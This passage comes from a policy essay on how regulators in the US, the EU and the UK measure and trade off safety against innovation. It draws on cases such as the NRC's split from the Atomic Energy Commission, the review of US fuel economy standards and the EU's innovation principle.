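US administrations have differed in how much they emphasise cost when reviewing rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *It's Time to Think Strategically About Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2018), the second Bush administration was open to reviews that increased a rule's benefits, and the Obama administration wanted rules to be "more effective" as well as less burdensome. President Trump's 2017 order, which ACUS summarises as requiring agencies to repeal two rules for each new one, hardly mentioned benefits. An agency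 working to such a target has to find out how much a rule costs firms, but has much less reason to find out how many accidents the rule prevents or which inventions it has kept off the market.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues in *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy* that agencies lack impartiality when they review their own rules. Outside review is also difficult, because agencies often fail to disclose all the assumptions behind their original forecasts, as American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022) found.

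The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Learning Through the Rulemaking Process* defends the EPA. The agency must revisit many of its standards periodically, and each time it uses data on how the existing rule has worked, which amounts to an informal review. That is a fair description of programmes whose rules are regularly revised, such as air quality. But it doesn't help with rules that nobody has to reopen, and other agencies with similar problems may never learn what the EPA has found.

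DeAngeli and Livermore, in *Congress's Role in Promoting Environmental Policy Evaluation*, say political, institutional and cultural barriers have prevented consistent reviews for decades, despite support from both major American parties. Senate bills that would require agencies to analyse major new rules after adoption have stalled. Fraas (2025), in *Administrative Initiatives to Advance Retrospective Analysis*, therefore suggests steps a president could take without Congress, including guidance on rigorous methods and specific projects at selected agencies. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, propose planning the evaluation while writing the rule, because some effects are hard to measure otherwise.

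### Agencies with one job

In 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors for safety. At public hearings in 1972, engineers who worked for the commission said that it had played down their doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and split its work between a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety, and a separate agency for research and development.

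The Federal Aviation Administration went through a milder version of the same change. By law, it had to regulate air travel in a way that promoted both the industry's development and its safety. In October 1996, five months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people aboard, Congress removed development from that duty and made safety the highest priority. The legislators who settled the final text wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict and did not expect the agency to reorganise itself.

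A single mandate largely determines what an agency measures. Suppose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes three extra years to review a new reactor, and a coal plant keeps running in the meantime. The commission's staff will study the chance that the reactor releases radiation. They have no duty to estimate how many people the coal plant's smoke makes ill, though the EPA has methods for doing so. In 2024 Congress took a small step toward a broader mandate by telling the commission to add to its mission statement that it would work efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement may change how staff think about delay, but it doesn't provide estimates of its effects.

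Agencies also take more blame for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed, as the FDA's critics complain. The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advised the government on new technologies, saw a similar bias among regulators in general. Its *Closing the gap* (2022) argues that when risks and benefits are both unclear, regulators tend to focus on the risks, and that they find it hard to do nothing once a harm is visible. The council wanted every assessment of a proposed rule to include a separate step that estimates the benefits the rule might prevent. This step is a useful reminder to consider them, but officials must estimate the value of products that don't exist yet, while they can often count the victims of an existing hazard.

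### Permission to ask questions

The Paperwork Reduction Act slows American agencies down when they want to survey people or firms. An agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then sends the plan to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and takes comments for another 30 days. OMB's approval lasts at most three years. NHTSA had to go through this process to keep collecting crash reports.

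The Act makes joint assessment harder in two ways. An agency has to show that the information is necessary for its own functions, and a safety agency can defend a question about injuries more easily than one about products that firms abandoned because of its rules. The agency must also state the burden on companies in hours, but it has no comparable number for what it would learn. Even asking the public which subjects to study may require clearance, according to Data Foundation's *Evidence-Based Policymaking*, a summary of a 2021 White House memo, although the memo also points agencies to more flexible procedures.

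Commercial secrecy keeps other evidence from regulators. A company knows which products it dropped and what its internal tests found, and it has good reasons to keep both from its competitors. It may also have reasons not to study a hazard, since a firm that reports one can face lawsuits, while a rival that never ran the study has nothing to disclose. Kenneth Oye told the 2016 London conference that policy should reward firms for revealing information and remove the penalties for doing so, through research funding and changes to liability and intellectual property law. IRGC also reports a proposal that regulated firms take part in government-funded research into emerging risks. Regulators would get newer knowledge and firms would face fewer surprises, but someone would have to guarantee that the research stayed independent.

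Governments can avoid some of these problems by collecting data through the rule itself. The Data Foundation's *Applying Systematic Regulatory Learning Post Loper Bright* reports testimony to Congress by Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations. She recommended that agencies build variation into rules, through pilots or different compliance dates for different firms, and create systems that gather data routinely. With staggered compliance dates, regulators can measure safety and innovation together, for example by comparing injuries and new products in the early and late groups.

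### Deciding everything at once

American procedure encourages an agency to settle a question once. The agency must predict the effects of a proposed rule, publish its analysis, answer public comments and defend the result in court, where judges check that its reasoning fits the evidence. To change the rule later, it must repeat most of these steps. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that agencies respond by putting everything they can think of into a single decision, and that no sensible agency would reopen a rule the courts had approved.

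Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, before officials approve a federal project such as a dam, they must judge whether it is likely to threaten a listed species at any time in the future. They can reconsider that judgment only if the government still controls the project and either new information appears or the project changes.

Having to decide before a product goes on sale probably makes the comparison between safety and innovation more lopsided, because many of the product's benefits depend on uses that people find later. An agency that could easily adjust its rule could wait for evidence on both.

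Craig and Ruhl drafted a model law that would create a separate procedure for such rules. An agency would first adopt a plan that sets out its goals, what it will monitor and the standards it must meet. It could then adjust its measures as results came in, stopping at fixed "pause points" to evaluate them before the next round. The model law keeps a role for public participation and the courts, and Craig and Ruhl stress that the procedure would suit only a minority of agency decisions. The main risk is that a powerful industry could use a series of small adjustments that few people notice to win a change it would have lost in a public rulemaking.

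### Who resists revision

Even where the law allows a review, the people affected may not want one. Oye explained why for industry, regulators and the public in turn. Established firms have done well under the existing rules, so tightening or loosening them may help a competitor. The Regulatory Horizons Council adds that these firms usually know the rules best and have the closest contacts with officials, so they can argue powerfully for keeping the rules as they are. The new firms that might gain from a revision may not exist yet.

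Regulators worry that reopening a standard will make its original reasons look weak, and that frequent changes will make it look arbitrary and strengthen demands to abolish it. The public has little time to follow the details of regulation, so officials often need a clear trigger, such as a disaster, before people will accept reform. Distrust can also stop the collection of evidence. David Reiner of the University of Cambridge told the same conference that opponents of shale gas in Europe resisted even pilot projects and exploratory wells because they feared that a small first step would make the rest inevitable.

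Better evidence would benefit each of these groups a little, but not enough for any of them to pay for it. Oye hoped that the US National Academies, universities, think tanks and a few specialised firms would make the case for it instead.

The mid-term review of American fuel economy standards shows several of these pressures at once. In 2012 the government set ambitious targets for cars up to 2025 and planned to review those for 2022 to 2025 before they took effect. The targets were meant partly to protect drivers from rising fuel prices, but the price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in 2012 to little more than $30 by January 2016. That month, John Graham of Indiana University warned the London conference that the review might prove politically difficult.

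In July 2016 the EPA, NHTSA and California's air regulator published a technical report that found carmakers could meet the targets at about the expected cost or less. On 12 January 2017, eight days before a change of president, the EPA decided to keep the targets, more than a year ahead of its deadline. In April 2018, under a new Administrator, it decided that they were too strict. The EPA and NHTSA relaxed them in 2020, and the EPA tightened its own standards again in 2021. The review had a set date and new evidence, as planned adaptation requires, but the targets still changed with each new administration.

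This was also one of the few reviews that weighed the spread of a technology against safety in the same calculation. In the 2018 proposal, the agencies argued that fuel-saving equipment makes new cars more expensive, so people keep older, less safe cars for longer. They estimated that looser targets would prevent about 12,700 road deaths over the lifetimes of the vehicles concerned. In the final rule in 2020, their estimate was about 3,300. The figure depends on how buyers respond to prices and how much they drive, and the agencies had revised their model in between. A joint assessment is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about behaviour, and here the agencies that wanted the change also chose the assumptions.

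### The EU's innovation principle

The EU has tried to consider innovation in the assessments it already makes before proposing a law. The idea came from a group of chief executives, who wrote to the presidents of the European Commission in 2013 and 2014 to complain that precaution too often took priority over innovation. The EU treaties contain a precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The "innovation principle" has no such legal basis and took the form of guidance, now called Tool #22, under which officials should consider how a proposal would affect research, new products and different kinds of firm.

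*Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Commission, used AI-assisted text analysis to examine the 219 impact assessments the Commission completed between 2020 and 2025.

| What the researchers looked for | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some use of foresight, such as scenarios or long-term trends | 66 | 30% |
| Criticism from the Commission's review board on points relevant to innovation | 54 | 25% |
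| An explicit assessment of effects on research and innovation | 40 | 18% |
| A direct mention of the innovation principle | 2 | 1% |
| A mention of Tool #22 | 1 | under 1% |

The researchers judged about two-thirds of the proposals relevant to innovation. Even if all 40 explicit assessments were for these proposals, they would cover little more than a quarter of them. The review board had reported a share of 35 per cent for 2017 and 2018, so attention to innovation may have fallen, though different people made the two counts using different methods. The only mention of the tool was in the assessment for the AI Act, which the researchers consider the most thorough example in their study. That assessment compared options by their effect on innovation, but the plan for monitoring the Act did not focus on innovation.

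The tool is optional, and few officials seem to have used it. Most assessments that discuss innovation assume that clear rules will encourage it and do not test that assumption against the alternatives. The guidance includes little on checking the effects of a law already in force, and many of the Commission's evaluations of existing laws remain unpublished. Urgent laws can skip the process entirely. The Digital Omnibus proposal, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly to help companies innovate, had no full impact assessment.

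Renda and colleagues recommend a dedicated service to help departments measure effects on innovation, and better guidance on evaluating laws after adoption. Renda helped to evaluate the innovation principle in 2019 and wrote some of the research that inspired it, so he has a stake in repairing the tool. A more radical proposal would replace the check on each law with regular reports on a whole sector, which could show the combined effect of several laws on the same firms. Bennear and Wiener make a similar criticism of reviewing American rules one at a time. There is little evidence that such checks work. Finland has issued guidance to people who draft laws, and a central unit in Denmark enforces a check, but researchers have not shown that either has led to more innovation.

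The Commission's newer plans concentrate on other obstacles. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes new European Innovation Act* (2026), the Act would help companies value their intellectual property and help public bodies in different countries buy research together.

### Learning agendas in the United States

The US Evidence Act, which became law in January 2019, requires the largest federal agencies to publish "learning agendas", which list questions they need to answer and plans for answering them. The law covers regulations as well as spending programmes, and The Regulatory Review's *The Evidence Act and Regulations* (2019) welcomed it as a way to get agencies to plan how they would evaluate their rules. A learning agenda is a natural place to ask about a rule's effects on both safety and innovation, such as how many crashes a vehicle standard has prevented and how many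 new designs it has delayed.

The first learning agendas covered 2022 to 2026 and had no dedicated funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *If We've Learned Anything It is that Learning Agendas Bring Evidence* describes them as mostly a compliance exercise so far, and says that staff dismissals and funding cuts have since made them harder to carry out. The federation supports learning agendas and has paired agencies with graduate students to help answer their questions, which suggests the agencies are short of researchers.

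Starting with the plans for fiscal year 2027, agencies write one "evidence plan" each year, whereas the learning agenda covered four years, according to Data Foundation's *Learning Agenda, Evidence Plans & Annual Evaluation Plans*. Under OMB's *Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), the plan contains three to five questions, each linked to a priority of the administration or the agency head. OMB must approve the questions, and the agency must complete the work on each within 12 months, using existing staff and resources.

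In the new format, each plan must say in advance how the agency will use the answer in its decisions. This is a clear improvement because it makes it harder for agencies to gather evidence without acting on it. The format's other requirements will probably exclude most questions about innovation and safety. The whole Department of Transportation, which includes both NHTSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, gets at most five questions. The research programme behind the fine-particle standard took ten years. Agencies may study one part of a larger question in a year, but if they need a new survey, the comment periods required by the Paperwork Reduction Act could take up three of those months.

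People can also influence regulation by choosing the questions that agencies study. A firm that wants a rule repealed would like officials to study the rule's costs, while a competitor protected by the rule would like them to study its benefits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agency Learning Agendas and Regulatory Research* warns agencies against people who try to shape the questions for their own gain. It suggests starting from the standard questions in a long-standing presidential order on regulation, which asks agencies to consider both the benefits and costs of a rule. A fixed list is harder to manipulate, and under the new format it would also protect the inquiry from an administration that wanted to hear only about the benefits or only about the costs.

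### The UK's Regulatory Innovation Office

The British government opened a Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024 and brought the work of the Regulatory Horizons Council into it. The office tries to speed up approvals and coordinate regulators in a few fields, including drones and AI in healthcare, and it has helped fund the MHRA's AI Airlock. It does not license products and cannot overrule a regulator.

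This keeps promotion separate from safety while giving someone the job of noticing delay. However, the office may judge itself by speed alone, because months saved are easy to count. If it also published what the regulator later learned about safety for each approval it helped speed up, it would produce the kind of joint record that most of the cases lack.

### Measuring together and deciding separately

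Bennear and Wiener recommend new guidance and new institutions to help agencies learn from one another's rules. A cross-agency body could compare rules overseen by different agencies, such as the FDA's accelerated approvals and California's permits for driverless cars. It would also be better placed than the issuing agency to say that a rule had failed. But it would depend on the agencies for data and for an understanding of how each rule works in practice, so it would need a legal right to the data.

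Such a body could find what separate offices would miss. Suppose, for example, that a government is deciding how long companies must study software that detects cancer in X-rays before selling it. A longer study catches more faulty products but delays the good ones. The effects on one year's new products might be as follows.

| Rule | Patients harmed by faulty products | Patients whose cancer doctors find too late because of the delay | Total |
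|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Six-month study | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| One-year study | 0 | 60 | 60 |

An office that counts only the victims of faulty products would choose the one-year study, while one that counts only the people harmed by delay would choose no study. Both counts are needed to see that the six-month study is the best of the three. The people harmed by delay are patients too, although governments would normally classify that harm as an innovation issue. In medicine and transport, much of the harm to a country from the late arrival of a good product is a loss of safety.

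The main objection to assessing innovation and safety together is that it could undo the reforms of 1974 and 1996. Companies can easily show what a delay costs them, while the harm from a bad product is often hard to trace. If a safety agency has to report on innovation, lobbyists gain a figure to use against it whenever it hesitates. Officials might then soften their decisions without being told to.

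This is a good argument against requiring the same officials to promote an industry and police it, but a weaker one against measuring innovation and safety together. The EPA publishes an estimate of the costs and benefits of each new air quality standard, even though its Administrator may not consider costs when choosing the limit. The National Transportation Safety Board gathers evidence on crashes and leaves the rules to other agencies. In both cases, the people who produce the evidence have no power to trade one goal for the other.

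Separate mandates also protect the public less than their defenders suggest. The Federal Aviation Administration lost its duty to promote the industry more than twenty years before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later found that Boeing had too much influence over the agency's oversight, partly because the agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The capture came from the agency's dependence on Boeing's staff and knowledge, which the change in its legal purpose had not reduced.

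Published figures can still create pressure to use them. When the EPA tried to withdraw its own particle limit in 2025, it argued partly that it should have considered costs, and a court refused to allow the withdrawal. A government that wants to measure innovation and safety together therefore needs a statute that says which figures the safety regulator may use. It should also assign the measurement to a body that neither licenses nor promotes products, and have that body choose its measures before any particular product is in dispute.
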